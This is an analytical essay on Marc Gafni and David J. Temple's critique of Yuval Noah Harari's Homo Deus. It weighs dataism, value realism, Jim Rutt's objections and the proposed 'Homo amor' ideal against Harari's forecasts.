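# Marc Gafni's critique of Yuval Noah Harari's Homo Deus, dataism and transhumanist futures

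## Harari's Homo Deus, dataism and the authors who answer it

*Homo Deus: A Brief History of Tomorrow*, by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, is about what people may try to become now that they have largely brought famine, plague and war under control. It came out in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. Marc Gafni, a philosopher and former rabbi, often criticizes the book. Gafni holds that value belongs to the structure of the universe, and he accuses Harari of treating it as a human invention. He makes the same complaint about the futures that Silicon Valley's technologists imagine. He writes much of this work with Zak Stein, a theorist of education, and sometimes with the philosopher Ken Wilber, under the shared pen name David J. Temple.

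Whether the criticism succeeds depends on what Harari claims, and his claims are easy to misread. He makes forecasts, explains creeds he distrusts, and occasionally gives his own views.

### The new projects

In "The New Human Agenda", the first chapter of *Homo Deus*, Harari (2016) begins by claiming that famine, plague and war have become manageable problems. By his figures, famine and malnutrition killed about 1 million people in 2010, while obesity killed 3 million and terrorists killed 7,697. He grants that hundreds of millions still go hungry, but he emphasizes that people now see a famine as somebody's failure, whereas their ancestors saw it as God's will.

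Harari thinks success breeds ambition, so he expects humanity to pursue immortality, happiness and divinity next. His case for the first begins with values that people already profess. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants a right to life with no age limit. Medicine treats each death as a technical failure, such as a clogged artery or a spreading tumour, and doctors who had beaten cancer would hardly refuse to work on Alzheimer's. No clear line separates curing disease from fighting death. Scientists also look for hard problems, investors would love to sell youth, and people fear dying, so Harari considers a war on death all but inevitable.

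Harari reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey think a healthy and wealthy person in 2050 will have a serious chance of cheating death a decade at a time. He calls hopes of eternal youth in this century premature, pointing out that modern medicine has saved people from dying early but "hasn't extended our natural life span by a single year".

Happiness is the second project. American output grew from $2 trillion to $12 trillion between 1950 and 2000, and Japanese real income rose fivefold between 1958 and 1987, yet people in both countries were about as satisfied in the 1990s as in the 1950s. Harari gives a psychological reason, that expectations rise as conditions improve, and a biological one, that biochemistry governs how good anyone can feel. If he is right about the biochemistry, more wealth will do little to make people happier, and anyone serious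 about happiness will end up altering brains and bodies.

That leads to the third project, upgrading *Homo sapiens* into what Harari calls Homo Deus. In a Carnegie Council talk also titled *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) described this as human design replacing natural selection, together with the first inorganic life after 4 billion years of organic life. "Godlike" here means having certain engineering powers. An upgraded human with no fixed lifespan could still be killed by a truck.

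### Algorithms, work and authority

The technologies that might turn people into gods might also make them superfluous. Harari (2017) argues for this in three steps in *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from *Homo Deus*. First, every animal, including humans, is an assemblage of algorithms (step-by-step procedures for reaching a result) shaped by natural selection. Second, a calculator's material doesn't affect the calculation, so two beads plus two beads equals four on a wooden abacus or an iron one. Third, Harari concludes that there is therefore no reason to think some human abilities will always be beyond machines.

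The conclusion removes a reason for confidence that machines must fall short, but it doesn't show that they will succeed, and it depends entirely on the first step. It also concerns only what machines can do. Harari calls them non-conscious, and nothing in the argument implies that they feel anything.

Harari's prediction about work assumes even less. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to shape spear points, find edible mushrooms and bandage wounds, whereas a robot taxi driver only has to drive. Harari cites a 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk from algorithms within 20 years. He accepts that new jobs will appear, but people would have to do them better than machines, and a 40-year-old cashier may not manage to become a designer of virtual worlds. Those left over would form a "useless class" of people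 who are unemployable as well as unemployed.

In the Carnegie Council talk, Harari uses "useless" to mean that armies and economies don't need these people, not that they are worthless. He argued that twentieth-century governments, including Hitler's and Stalin's, paid for schools, hospitals and sewers because they needed soldiers and workers. Elites who need neither may stop paying, he warned, and the masses would then lose their bargaining power and with it their political power. His language is harsher in the extract, where he asks what is so sacred about "useless bums" who spend their days on artificial experiences. He presents this as a question liberalism would have to answer, but readers have some reason to take offence.

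Algorithms may take over decisions as well as jobs. In the talk, Harari described how the source of authority has changed. In medieval Europe it came from God, through scripture and priests. Humanism moved it to human feelings, so the voter decides who rules, the customer decides what a good car is, and an act between consenting adults that harms nobody cannot be wrong. Now, he said, authority is passing to data. Amazon recommends books based on past purchases, a Kindle records which pages its owner reads slowly, and a Kindle with biometric sensors could record how each sentence affected the reader's blood pressure. An algorithm with that much information might advise people whom to marry. It would only need to choose better than the average person, who often chooses badly.

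The essay *A constructive critique of Sapiens and Homo Deus*, on the site naml.us, finds a gap here. People had two reasons to trust their own judgement over an outsider's: the outsider knew them less well and did not share their interests. Better data removes only the first reason, since a company that knows a customer perfectly may still want something the customer does not. This is a good objection to the claim that authority *ought* to pass to algorithms. It is a weaker objection to the prediction that authority will pass to them, because people may hand over their choices for convenience.

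### Dataism

Harari calls the outlook that would justify this transfer dataism. Miessler's *Some Thoughts on Dataism* quotes the book's definition, in which the universe consists of data flows and the value of anything is its contribution to data processing. Under this creed, humans lose their special standing and matter only as long as they process data well. The American Scholar's *More Than Human* explains that, in Harari's account, the great sin is to block the flow of data.

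The word "dataism" is older than Homo Deus. In February 2013 David Brooks, a columnist at The New York Times, wrote that if asked to name the rising philosophy of the day, he would say it was "data-ism". He meant that relying on data could correct people's biases and reveal patterns they had missed. Harari expanded this milder claim about method into a doctrine about what is valuable.

Harari calls humanism and dataism religions and casts dataism as humanism's successor. *The Misguided Pessimism of Homo Deus* (proto.life, 2017) quotes his description of modernity as a deal in which "humans agree to give up meaning, in exchange for power". In his account, humanism rescued the societies that took this deal by providing a new source of meaning in human experience. If algorithms come to understand that experience better than the people who have it, Harari expects humanism to lose its basis.

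He also describes a rival successor, techno-humanism. According to the book notes in Open Source Ecology's *Homo Deus*, its adherents agree that *Homo sapiens* has run its course and conclude that people should use technology to create a superior model. Unlike dataists, techno-humanists keep human beings at the centre, in improved form.

The naml.us essay argues that dataism is incoherent, on grounds that go back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. To count something as data, one must first separate it from noise, which means deciding what it should help to predict. Counting everything doesn't work either, because the laws of physics conserve the total information in the universe, so no one could ever increase it. Dataism was supposed to define what matters, but "more data processing" becomes a usable goal only after somebody has decided which data are interesting. The essay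 accepts that real enthusiasts share this confusion, and faults Harari for not pointing it out.

### Money, nations and the test of suffering

Harari's forecasts rest on a theory of what exists, the part Gafni attacks most directly. According to SuperSummary's *Homo Deus*, Chapter 4 divides reality into three layers. Objective reality, such as mountains, viruses and gravity, exists whatever anyone believes. Subjective reality, such as a headache, exists in one mind. Intersubjective reality exists because many people share a belief in it.

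Money is the standard example. A banknote is an objective piece of paper, and the pleasure of finding one in an old coat is subjective. The note's power to buy bread is intersubjective. The baker will still take it if one person stops believing in the currency, but not if everybody does. Nations and companies work the same way, and they are powerful. Toyota has no body or mind, yet it can own land and defend itself in court.

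Harari writes, in a sentence that naml.us quotes, that no amount of data can prove murder wrong, though human society cannot survive without such judgements. The naml.us essay answers that every proof needs a premise. If we grant that society should survive, the wrongness of murder follows well enough. On why society should survive, the essayist agrees with Harari that people simply start from a commitment. Value realists deny this, because they hold that some things are valuable whether or not anyone believes so. Gafni's charge that Harari turns value into fiction stems from this disagreement.

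Harari does have one fixed test for telling fiction from reality: "If it can suffer, it's real." He proposes it in remarks that the website Awakin edited together from several sources. Germany lost the First World War but did not suffer, because it has no mind, though Germans did. Likewise, a bank does not suffer when it fails, nor does the dollar when it loses value. *Book Review*, a LessWrong review of *Homo Deus*, reports the same test from the book.

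Taken literally, the test conflicts with the three layers, since a mountain is real but cannot suffer. It makes sense as a test for things that people talk about as if they had interests of their own, such as nations, corporations and gods. Used that way it has moral force, because it implies that people should not sacrifice creatures that can suffer for the sake of such entities. Harari plainly cares about suffering, in animals as well as people. But the test does not justify the step from "this pain is real" to "this pain is bad, whatever anyone thinks of it". A realist would say that Harari relies on that step all the time without admitting it. Harari could reply that caring about pain is a commitment like any other, and that he is happy to make it.

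### How far Harari endorses the future he describes

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. *Homo Deus* features many transhumanists, and Harari takes their money and influence seriously but does not share their programme. In *The New Human Agenda*, he writes that being content with present gains and protecting the planet "might indeed be the wisest course of action", but that humankind is unlikely to follow it. In the Carnegie Council talk, he warned that the rich could turn themselves into a biological caste, and that people who re-engineer minds they barely understand could cause an inner version of the ecological crisis. When TIME asked what goal he would add to bliss, immortality and divinity, he chose truth, particularly understanding our own minds.

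Harari is close to the transhumanists on one point. He asserts in his own voice that people die of technical glitches, with "nothing metaphysical about it".

He also insists that the book's scenarios are "possibilities rather than prophecies", a phrase that several reviewers repeat. Foresight International quotes his description of the predictions as "an invitation to change the future". At the Carnegie Council he showed a night photograph of Korea, with the South brightly lit and the North dark, to illustrate how the same people with the same technology can make different choices. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Homo Deus* was not quite persuaded, and observed that after the disclaimer Harari builds a strong case for one very specific outcome. His talk supports the reviewer's point. He called it "very likely" that *Homo sapiens* as we know it will disappear within a century or two, and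 said he would stand behind his prediction that artificial intelligence will transform the job market. He seems to regard the technology as more or less settled but the politics as open.

Harari is explicit about his doubts over dataism. He closes the book with three questions, and the first, which Public Discourse (2018) quotes, is "Are organisms really just algorithms, and is life really just data processing?" The second is whether intelligence or consciousness is more valuable. He thus ends by treating the premise of his argument about machines as an open question, and he leaves the question about value to the reader. The reviewer in Public Discourse found this confusing, and it does make it hard to call Harari a dataist.

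### Gafni, Stein and David J. Temple

Gafni has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and has written more than twenty books, including the three-volume *Radical Kabbalah*. He leads the Center for World Philosophy and Religion with Stein, who has a Harvard doctorate in the philosophy of education. They founded it with Wilber, the creator of Integral Theory. The Center uses the name David J. Temple for joint work. Gafni and Stein are the main authors, and others join them for particular projects. Wilber is the third author of *First Principles and First Values*, a set of forty-two propositions with a prefatory note dated October 2023, so the book's claims belong to all three men, not to Gafni alone.

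They call their philosophy CosmoErotic Humanism. In *Introduction from the New Book on "First Principles & First Values"*, Temple traces the risk of global catastrophe to failed worldviews as well as to failures of economics, politics and technology. Temple considers the worst of these failures to be the belief that humans invented value. Temple blames a materialism that treats only what physics describes as real, and a postmodernism that calls values social constructs. Temple also disagrees with conservatives who defend a fixed list of eternal values, arguing that values are eternal but also evolve. Temple proposes counting value and consciousness among the basic parts of the universe, alongside matter and energy, and building on them a shared "Story of Value", an account of the world and what matters in it that is meant to be true.

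Evolution, in this story, is driven by desire for contact and wholeness, which Temple calls Eros. The introduction offers a formula for one of its basic values:

Intimacy = shared identity × [relative] otherness × mutuality (recognition + feeling + value + purpose)

This is a compressed definition, and Temple says at once that it is not mathematics. It means that the parties share an identity, stay distinct, and recognise, feel, value and intend things together. It fits a family well. Temple also applies it to atoms, in which subatomic particles form a new whole without ceasing to exist, and contrasts this growth of complexity with the second law of thermodynamics. The two do not conflict, because the law allows order to increase in one place while disorder increases overall. The larger difficulty is that physics describes forces between particles, not feeling or purpose. Temple concedes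 this by presenting the work as an interpretation of science, a "scientific metaphysics" in the tradition of Peirce and Whitehead, and by leaving the full arguments to later volumes.

In the prefatory note, Temple cites Harari's *Homo Deus* and his earlier history of humankind, *Sapiens*, as popular books that assume value is unreal, and notes that prime ministers, presidents and corporate leaders have endorsed them. The proposed alternative is Homo amor, Gafni's name for a future human who lives by love and by value regarded as real. *Exit the Silicon Maze* extends the critique to Silicon Valley.

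## Gafni's charge that Harari turns value into fiction

In "To the Reader", the prefatory note to *First Principles and First Values*, Temple complains that Harari takes for granted that value is not real, and therefore calls Harari's claims dogmatic as well as postmodern.

Temple thinks the error does practical harm. If value is only a human contrivance, a tree seems to be worth what it sells for and a person what he contributes to society, and Temple blames such thinking for centuries of damage. Temple adds that any new story meant to unite humanity would then have to be "an imposed fiction". Both inferences are hasty. A family that refuses to sell a grandfather's watch values it above its price, even if the value comes entirely from the family. People can also agree on a constitution they know they wrote themselves, without anyone imposing it.

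"Postmodern" is a poor description of Harari. In *Nexus*, his 2024 book on information networks, he attacks the view that there is no objective truth and that power is the only reality. He attributes this view to today's populists, to Michel Foucault and Edward Said, and before them to Marx. He also calls it incoherent, because it implies that the people who hold it must be after power too. Fair Observer calls him an exponent of postmodern culture, but its complaint is that he cares only about what is useful. His doubts about value come from his confidence in science, so he belongs with the materialists whom Temple also blames.

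The charge that Harari is "dogmatic" is more serious. MAHB's *Yuval Harari* similarly argues that he exposes other people's fictions while relying on fictions of his own that he doesn't acknowledge. Whether the charge of dogmatism is fair depends on how Harari argues that life has no meaning.

### Can a pure fiction hold people together?

Gafni developed his own argument in two online broadcasts in the autumn of 2024, just after *Nexus* appeared. He attached to each a short statement that he calls an "Evolutionary Love Code". In the first, on 15 September, Gafni (2024), in *Yuval Harari Got It So Wrong!*, declares that value and story are both real and that people can distort both. The second, on 6 October, contains the argument against Harari. Gafni (2024), in *No “NEXUS” Without Shared Value*, reasons roughly as follows:

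1. Shared stories hold societies together.
2. A purely fictional story could not do this.
3. So any story that does it must agree with the nature of reality, at least in part.

Harari accepts the first step. The journalist Ezra Klein introduced an interview with him by saying that Harari has one major topic, cooperation (Klein 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*). In the IMF's *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (2024), Harari says that strangers who believe the same mythology can build hospitals or fight holy wars together.

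Harari rejects the second step, which Gafni asserts in his code without giving a reason. Harari explains differently why stories bind people. In Audible's *With “Nexus,” Yuval Noah Harari gives AI the big-history treatment*, he compares information to music, which can be bad but not fake because it has no truth value, yet still gets people in a club dancing together. He expects truth to lose in an open competition with fiction, because research takes time and money while making up fiction takes almost none. If he is right, a story can bind people without any contact with reality, and being accurate may even put it at a disadvantage.

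Harari's favourite example is money, a fiction he calls the most successful story ever told. Gafni could reply that money works only because bread really feeds people and trade really helps both sides. That is true, and it makes "fiction" a misleading word. "This note will buy a loaf" is true whenever the baker accepts the note, but it is true because people believe it, as Harari holds. The facts that money depends on are about hungry creatures who want to trade, and they don't support Temple's much larger claim that "value precedes life".

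The European witch-hunts are a harder case for Gafni, because the central belief, that people had made pacts with Satan, was false and still brought accusers, judges and executioners together. Ham, in *The Hammer of Witches*, tells how the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer refused to accept the verdict in a case at Innsbruck, until the bishop of Brixen expelled him on grounds of insanity. Kramer returned to Cologne and in 1486 finished the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or *Hammer of Witches*, a long treatise on how to deal with witchcraft. Wink (2025), in *Information has no essential link to truth*, reports from *Nexus* that the treatise became an international bestseller and far outsold the 1543 book in which Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planets.

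Gafni's code allows him to answer that such stories are "fictional only in part". He could say that the witch-hunters wanted to protect their neighbours from evil, and that this concern was real even though Kramer distorted it. But the same answer is available for every successful story, because a story has to involve something people care about in order to move them. No successful story could therefore count as wholly fictional. This makes the conclusion safe from counterexamples, but it then amounts to little more than the claim that people respond to what they care about, and Harari would agree with that.

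A bolder version of the claim is that stories hold people together better, or for longer, the closer they come to the truth about value. The sales of Kramer's book are short-run evidence against this, and a cruel creed that kept a society stable for centuries would be stronger evidence. But to test the claim, Gafni would need a way to judge how much truth about value a story contains before finding out how long it lasts, and his code doesn't include one. Even if it did, a story might succeed because it fits some part of reality other than value. Ham describes Kramer's conviction that women were weak, lustful and immoral. If Kramer's readers shared that contempt, the book was helped by a real fact about them that was hardly a value.

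Gafni adds that the belief in binding fictions is "the hidden premise of all totalitarianism". This is doubtful as history, because Nazi and Soviet leaders presented their doctrines as true and cited race science or the laws of history to support them. His worry makes more sense applied to a cynical ruler who regards every story as a tool. Harari does call stories tools, and in GZERO Media's *Why the world isn't fair* he compares them to a knife, which can be used to commit a murder, save a patient in surgery or cut a salad. The comparison depends on people already being able to tell murder from surgery, and Gafni can fairly ask where Harari gets the standard for doing so.

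### What Harari wrote about meaning

Gafni's best evidence is a sentence from *Sapiens*, which he cited in episode 314 of The Jim Rutt Show, *Zak Stein and Marc Gafni on the Nature of Everything* (1 August 2025). He told Rutt that Harari considers any meaning people give their lives a delusion and now writes children's books to teach the same lesson.

The quotation is almost exact. Harari writes in *Sapiens* that "any meaning that people ascribe to their lives is just a delusion". He says that the scientist who finds meaning in adding to human knowledge, the soldier who finds it in defending his homeland and the entrepreneur who finds it in building a company are no less deluded than a crusader.

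Gafni leaves out the setting, a chapter about happiness. Harari first considers the theory that happiness is pleasant sensation, then the theory that it is finding one's life meaningful. For the second he cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that raising children is rather unpleasant moment by moment, although most parents call their children their chief source of happiness. Harari then asks whether medieval people were happy because of delusions about the afterlife. He answers that they were, and adds that "from a purely scientific viewpoint" human life has no meaning, because evolution has no purpose and the universe would probably carry on if the Earth blew up. He calls the result "quite a depressing conclusion" and turns to a third theory, from Buddhism, that people should try to know the truth about themselves and stop chasing feelings. He ends by warning that it is too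 early for rigid conclusions. WORLD's *From Wells to Harari* quotes the same passage and also omits the words about science.

Restoring them helps Harari less than one might expect. They limit his first claim, that life has no meaning, to what science can detect. His conclusion about delusion, which begins with "Hence", has no such limit. If science finds no meaning in life, it cannot confirm anyone's sense of meaning, but that doesn't show that the sense of meaning is false, as a delusion must be. Harari also needs the premise that whatever science cannot find does not exist. He gives no argument for it here, so Temple's "dogmatic" is fair on this point.

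Harari makes similar claims elsewhere. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes his view that "the meaning we ascribe to what we see is generated by our own minds". He applies this to Jerusalem, where he says the objective facts are stones and buildings and the holiness comes from the visitor. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, he headed a passage "Life is not a story" because he thinks people wrongly expect the universe to have heroes and villains. Temple believes almost exactly the opposite, that stories are part of the structure of reality and the universe has plotlines.

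Gafni is right that Harari denies any cosmic meaning, but a life can matter without being part of a cosmic plan. In the same chapter of *Sapiens*, Harari writes that industrial farming might be the greatest crime in history, if even a tenth of what animal-rights activists claim is true. He also insists that Truganini, an Aboriginal Tasmanian, is "no less important than Homer Simpson". These are judgements of value, whether or not his philosophy entitles him to make them. Gafni therefore goes too far when he tells Rutt that Harari regards human rights as complete nonsense. Harari says in *Nexus* that *Homo Deus* warned of a future in which the freedom of information would override the rights of human beings. He thinks people invented those rights, but he plainly wants to keep them.

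Calling something intersubjective, then, does not make it worthless. In an extract from *21 Lessons* published by Scroll.in, Harari observes that people do not strictly separate knowing that something is a convention from believing it is inherently valuable. Almost anyone who thinks hard about Microsoft will agree that it is a legal fiction, but 99 percent of the time people treat corporations as if they were as real as tigers.

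Gafni still has reason to worry. When a currency collapses because everyone has lost faith in it, nobody has made a mistake. If rights work the same way, slaveholders would violate no rights in a society where everyone, including the slaves, accepted slavery. Harari's suffering test would show that the slaves' pain is real, but not that it counts against slavery.

### Rutt's objections to both sides

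Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, studies complex systems and chairs the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. He dislikes Harari's materialism almost as much as his guests do, but he doesn't accept their alternative.

Rutt disagreed with Harari about an example that Stein attributed to Harari. In it, someone cuts open Rutt's brain and finds neurons, but no Rutt who makes choices or has a dignity that human rights could protect. Rutt said he had been an early fan of Harari but called this a classic error. In his view, patterns of activity are as real as the atoms that take part in them, and cutting the brain open stops the activity. He considers consciousness a case of emergence, in which a complex system has properties that its parts do not have on their own. In The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 328 Brendan Graham Dempsey Interviews Jim Rutt on Minimum Viable Metaphysics* (2025), he treated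 downward causation, the power of a whole to affect its parts, as the main claim of emergence.

This explains well where Rutt is, but it explains his rights less well, because a right is not a pattern in its owner's brain. The obvious extension is to look for rights in patterns across a society, in the habits of courts, police and neighbours. Those patterns are real by Rutt's standards, but they are also very close to what Harari calls intersubjective, so on rights the two men may disagree mainly about the word "fiction".

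Rutt and Gafni disagree more fundamentally. Rutt said that morality has no foundations, and that people find themselves somewhere between the smallest lengths in physics and the size of the universe and work out right and wrong with those around them. He also said that he holds his values strongly enough to kill for them in the right circumstances. Gafni replied that Rutt must either be crazy, to consider killing for values that are made up, or be responding to something real and too modest to admit it. Rutt rejected both descriptions and said his values came from his family, his neighbourhood and his colleagues, and from the fact that humans are apes.

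Gafni's choice leaves out parents who would die for their children because of how humans evolved and grew up. Learning the cause does not make them crazy. Killing is harder to defend this way, because the person killed may not share the killer's values. Rutt allowed that other peoples, such as the Aztecs and the Carthaginians, lived in ways that would horrify his listeners. He can oppose them, but it is hard to see how he could tell them they were mistaken without foundations for his values. This is a weakness of his view, though it doesn't prove the view false.

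Stein instead drew on Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who studied how moral reasoning develops and argued against anthropologists who took cultural variety as evidence for relativism. Stein compared moral learning to building a bridge. A bad bridge falls down in any culture, and almost every culture condemns lying to family members who depend on you. He inferred that in morality, as in engineering, people deal with a reality and fail when they misread it. He added that teachers have to assume this, because they cannot raise children to follow norms while calling those norms arbitrary.

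Rutt replied that he had never called them arbitrary. Human nature limits them, and so does game theory, the study of how each party's best choice depends on what others do. A family whose members lie to one another falls apart and raises fewer children, so natural selection works against such lying.

Both men can explain why people everywhere condemn such lies, but Rutt needs fewer assumptions. The bridge comparison also fits his view, since a bridge fails relative to someone's wish to cross it, and a family of liars fails relative to the aim of raising children. The realists have a better case where evolution and morality conflict. Gafni recalled the writer Howard Bloom telling him that groups always look after their own and slaughter outsiders. Gafni had replied that people's care for their own group is just as much a fact, and that their mistake is to define that group too narrowly. Game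 theory explains loyalty within a group and often trade between groups, but it gives the strong much less reason to treat powerless strangers well. Rutt didn't address this point.

He pressed his guests hardest on how far down the levels of emergence value extends. New rules apply at each level, he argued, so it makes no sense to talk of sexual attraction before sex evolved. He asked what value was in organic chemistry before there was life. Stein answered that only some of the possible reactions took hold and led to life, and that this selection shows value was already present. Rutt objected that much of this could have happened differently. For instance, the molecules of life have a fixed handedness, but their mirror images would have worked just as well.

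A second objection to Stein is that something can last without being good, as the smallpox virus did for many centuries. Gafni suggested that Rutt's real patterns and his own first values were nearly the same, but a pattern can be real without being worth anything. Rutt conceded near the end that an electron and a proton could be grouped with a couple at a disco because both pairs move towards each other, though he found the category very thin. Gafni answered that there is both continuity and discontinuity between the levels. He didn't identify anything the two pairs share that would make the electron and proton's attraction valuable.

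Rutt concluded that people create value, so life is not pointless. He can therefore reject Harari's picture of the brain without accepting Gafni's claim that the universe is full of value, and Gafni cannot establish that claim by refuting Harari's picture.

### From "is" to "ought"

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the change. Harari accepts this gap between facts and values when he writes that no data can prove murder wrong. Gafni and his co-authors seem more vulnerable to Hume's objection because they draw values from the history of the cosmos.

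They answer by denying that the facts were ever free of value. Temple presents first principles and first values as an account of both what the universe does and what it "aspires to". A sympathetic overview in the Pattern and Process newsletter, also titled *First Principles and First Values*, describes them as "inherent 'oughts' of existence" with which people must align themselves. This avoids Hume's objection logically, because the premises already include an "ought". But Temple must still show that the premise is true and explain why anyone should share the universe's aspirations.

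The second task is awkward because the universe has more than one tendency. Complexity has grown on Earth, but physicists expect the universe as a whole to decline slowly into heat death, when no usable energy will be left. Gafni asked Rutt to set heat death aside as a different conversation, but it bears directly on this one. Anyone who treats the growth of complexity as the aim of the cosmos and its loss as a mere fact must already think complexity is better.

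*What the &#%! Is Value?* (Temple, 2025), an episode from December 2025, offers a definition that might help: "Value is clarified desire." On this view, raw desire isn't enough, so Kramer's wish to rid the world of witches need not count as a value. According to the episode notes, value is also as real as mathematics, which Stein and Rutt had agreed is partly found and partly made. But mathematicians who start from the same axioms can check one another's proofs, and a theorem doesn't tell anyone what to do. There needs to be a comparable way to check whether a desire has been clarified. Otherwise, "clarified" will simply mean "good" and the definition will be circular.

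Temple's proposed check is a method called anthro-ontology, which relies on an "eye of value", a capacity to perceive value directly. According to the Pattern and Process overview, the method has seven steps, starting with deep introspection and then looking for similarities across cultures and for biological evidence. The later steps are important because introspection alone would not have corrected Kramer, who presumably felt that he saw evil clearly. They could expose an obsession peculiar to one person or culture, but they could not settle the dispute with Rutt, who also expects cultures to agree on a good deal because the same kind of ape created them all.

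## Homo amor as the alternative to Homo Deus

Gafni and his co-authors think that people who took value to be real would live so differently that they would deserve a new name. In *Homo Amor Universalis*, Gafni and the futurist Barbara Marx Hubbard, who founded the Evolutionary Church together, describe the new human as someone who "incarnates Evolutionary Love". Kosmic Garden's *CosmoErotic Humanism Philosophy in a Time Between Worlds* credits the "Homo Amor Hypothesis" to Gafni and Hubbard, along with Stein, Ervin Laszlo and Howard Bloom.

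Homo amor became a book title in *Homo Amor Manifesto* (Temple, 2025). Much of the book is older than its title. It has the same number of propositions as *First Principles and First Values* and repeats that book's prefatory note almost word for word. The new foreword is by Wouter Torfs and Stephanie Valcke, business leaders who study with Gafni and help to run the organisation behind his think tank.

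Gafni mostly implies the contrast between Homo amor and Homo Deus. Three of the *Manifesto*'s section titles describe a move from Homo sapiens to Homo amor, but none mentions Homo Deus, and the prefatory note mentions *Homo Deus* only in passing. Gafni comes closer to a direct contrast in his broadcast of 15 September 2024 against Harari. The notes on One Mountain, Many Paths (2024), his weekly programme, include a sentence promising "the fulfilment of Homo sapien as Homo amor", but the same sentence appears in the notes to broadcasts on other subjects.

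### The fourth Big Bang

Temple places Homo amor in a history of four "Big Bangs". According to the Pattern and Process overview, *First Principles and First Values*, the first three produced matter, life and mind, in that order, and the fourth is a conscious awareness of cosmic unity that is still emerging. The philosopher Holmes Rolston III had already described the first three in *Three Big Bangs*, using "big bang" as a metaphor for the opening of entirely new possibilities.

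Matter, life and mind exist, but Gafni's fourth Big Bang is largely a hope. The psychologist Gregg Henriques, whose scheme has the same first three levels, puts culture fourth, which also already exists. Gafni's own count has varied too, and in Patheos' *Marc Gafni on Evolutionary We Space* (2015) he called a similar awakening the "sixth big bang".

Temple does not claim that the change is inevitable, since people can choose to regress as well as to grow. The change also does not seem to require new biology, since Temple counts the biblical Abraham as an early example of Homo amor, and Abraham presumably had an ordinary human body. The fourth Big Bang is best read as a proposal about how to live.

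### Unique Self and its symphony

Homo amor is mainly a change in a person's sense of who they are. In a May 2026 episode of *Conversations with David J. Temple*, Gafni distinguishes three kinds of self. A separate self believes it stands apart from everyone else. True Self is the single field of consciousness and value that everyone shares. Unique Self is that field as it appears in a particular person, or, as Gafni puts it, reality having "a Zak experience".

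In *Infinite Intimate*, a 2025 dialogue with Stein and the philosopher Matt Segall, Gafni said that both West and East confuse separateness with uniqueness. The Western Enlightenment bases human dignity on being separate, and mystics try to get beyond the separate self. Gafni thinks people can give up separateness and remain unique. He expects jealousy and rivalry to disappear once people see that nobody else can be them.

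That is optimistic, because two nurses who want the same job are still rivals, however irreplaceable each feels. Uniqueness alone doesn't confer dignity either, since every pebble is unique. Gafni also needs the premise that the whole each person expresses is itself valuable, which brings him back to his dispute with Harari and Rutt.

Together these selves form what Gafni calls the Unique Self Symphony. In One Mountain, Many Paths' *Sensemaking in a Time Between Worlds*, each person has "a crucial instrument to play" in a self-organising orchestra. Temple extends the image to nations and religions, which should keep their own melodies within a shared piece of music. Temple prefers federations of strong nation-states to a homogenised global order, which could open the way to totalitarianism. The image is attractive, but it offers little guidance on resolving conflicts, such as how two countries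 that claim the same river should divide its water.

### The intimacy formula in an atom and a company

Intimacy holds the symphony together. Temple's formula for intimacy multiplies shared identity, otherness and mutuality. It is not meant as mathematics, but the multiplication matters because a product is zero if any factor is zero. Two people with no shared identity are therefore not intimate, and neither are two people who have merged until no otherness remains.

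Temple's simplest example is the atom. In hydrogen, a proton and an electron acquire a shared identity as an atom, but each continues to exist, so there is still otherness. Temple holds that they "in some sense" recognise each other and feel a "proto-desire" to touch. They share a purpose because they function together as an atom, with abilities that neither had alone. Temple dates the first atoms to about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, as cosmologists do. Gafni told Segall that they formed after 3 seconds, when the universe was far too hot for atoms.

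Opposite electric charges already explain why the electron and proton attract each other, and the formula predicts nothing further. In *Does Love Really Make the World Go Round?*, Visser made a similar complaint about Gafni's 2012 book *Your Unique Self*, writing that "you can't make molecules with metaphors". Even the sympathetic essay *A Threefold Cosmological Critique*, from the Pattern and Process newsletter, finds Temple's reading of atomic bonds unconvincing, though it considers comparisons between complex physical and social systems easier to defend.

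The formula fits a company much better. Gafni's example is General Motors, whose divisions have to produce a car together. They share an identity as one firm but keep their separate jobs, and they need to recognise each other's work, feel each other's difficulties, and agree on what matters and what they are trying to build. Temple observes that companies break down when divisions develop rival identities and measure success by beating one another. The formula's terms can distinguish good cases from bad ones here because a sales division can ignore the engineers, which an electron cannot do to a proton.

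But a cigarette maker might score very well. Its divisions could trust and care about one another and share the purpose of selling cigarettes. Gafni argues in the *Conversations* episode that a value cut off from all the others becomes "anti-value" and grows like a cancer. By that argument, loyalty among the staff would be a corrupted value if it excluded the smokers. This is a sensible moral judgement, but it comes from concern for the smokers, and the formula doesn't settle how far the shared identity should extend.

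### The two figures compared

| | Homo Deus | Homo amor |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Bodies, brains and lifespan | Identity, desires and beliefs about value |
| By what means | Biotechnology and computing | A new Story of Value, and the clarification of desire |
| Who benefits | Perhaps only those who can pay | Everyone, in principle, and other living things |
| What counts as success | Long life, happiness and godlike powers | Deeper intimacy between distinct people, and humanity's survival |

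The comparison favors Homo amor because Homo amor is an ideal and Homo Deus is a forecast. Harari himself warns that the benefits of Homo Deus would be unequal. Homo amor and Homo Deus are also compatible, because a woman who lived to 150 with an engineered heart could be loving and regard value as real, and nothing in the definition of Homo amor would require her to refuse the heart.

Temple and Harari differ most over what people should work on first. Temple fears that people who gain enormous powers without wisdom about value will destroy themselves. Harari has a similar fear, but he doesn't think the solution depends on showing that value belongs to the cosmos.

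### Why the authors start with worldview

Temple's plan depends on a theory of society adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the anthropologist Marvin Harris. In this theory, infrastructure is technology and the built environment, social structure is laws, contracts and governments, and superstructure is a society's stories, philosophies and values. Temple accepts that the three depend on one another but calls superstructure the root cause, and concludes that changing the story is the most effective way to change everything else. This reverses the view of Harris, who gave priority to infrastructure.

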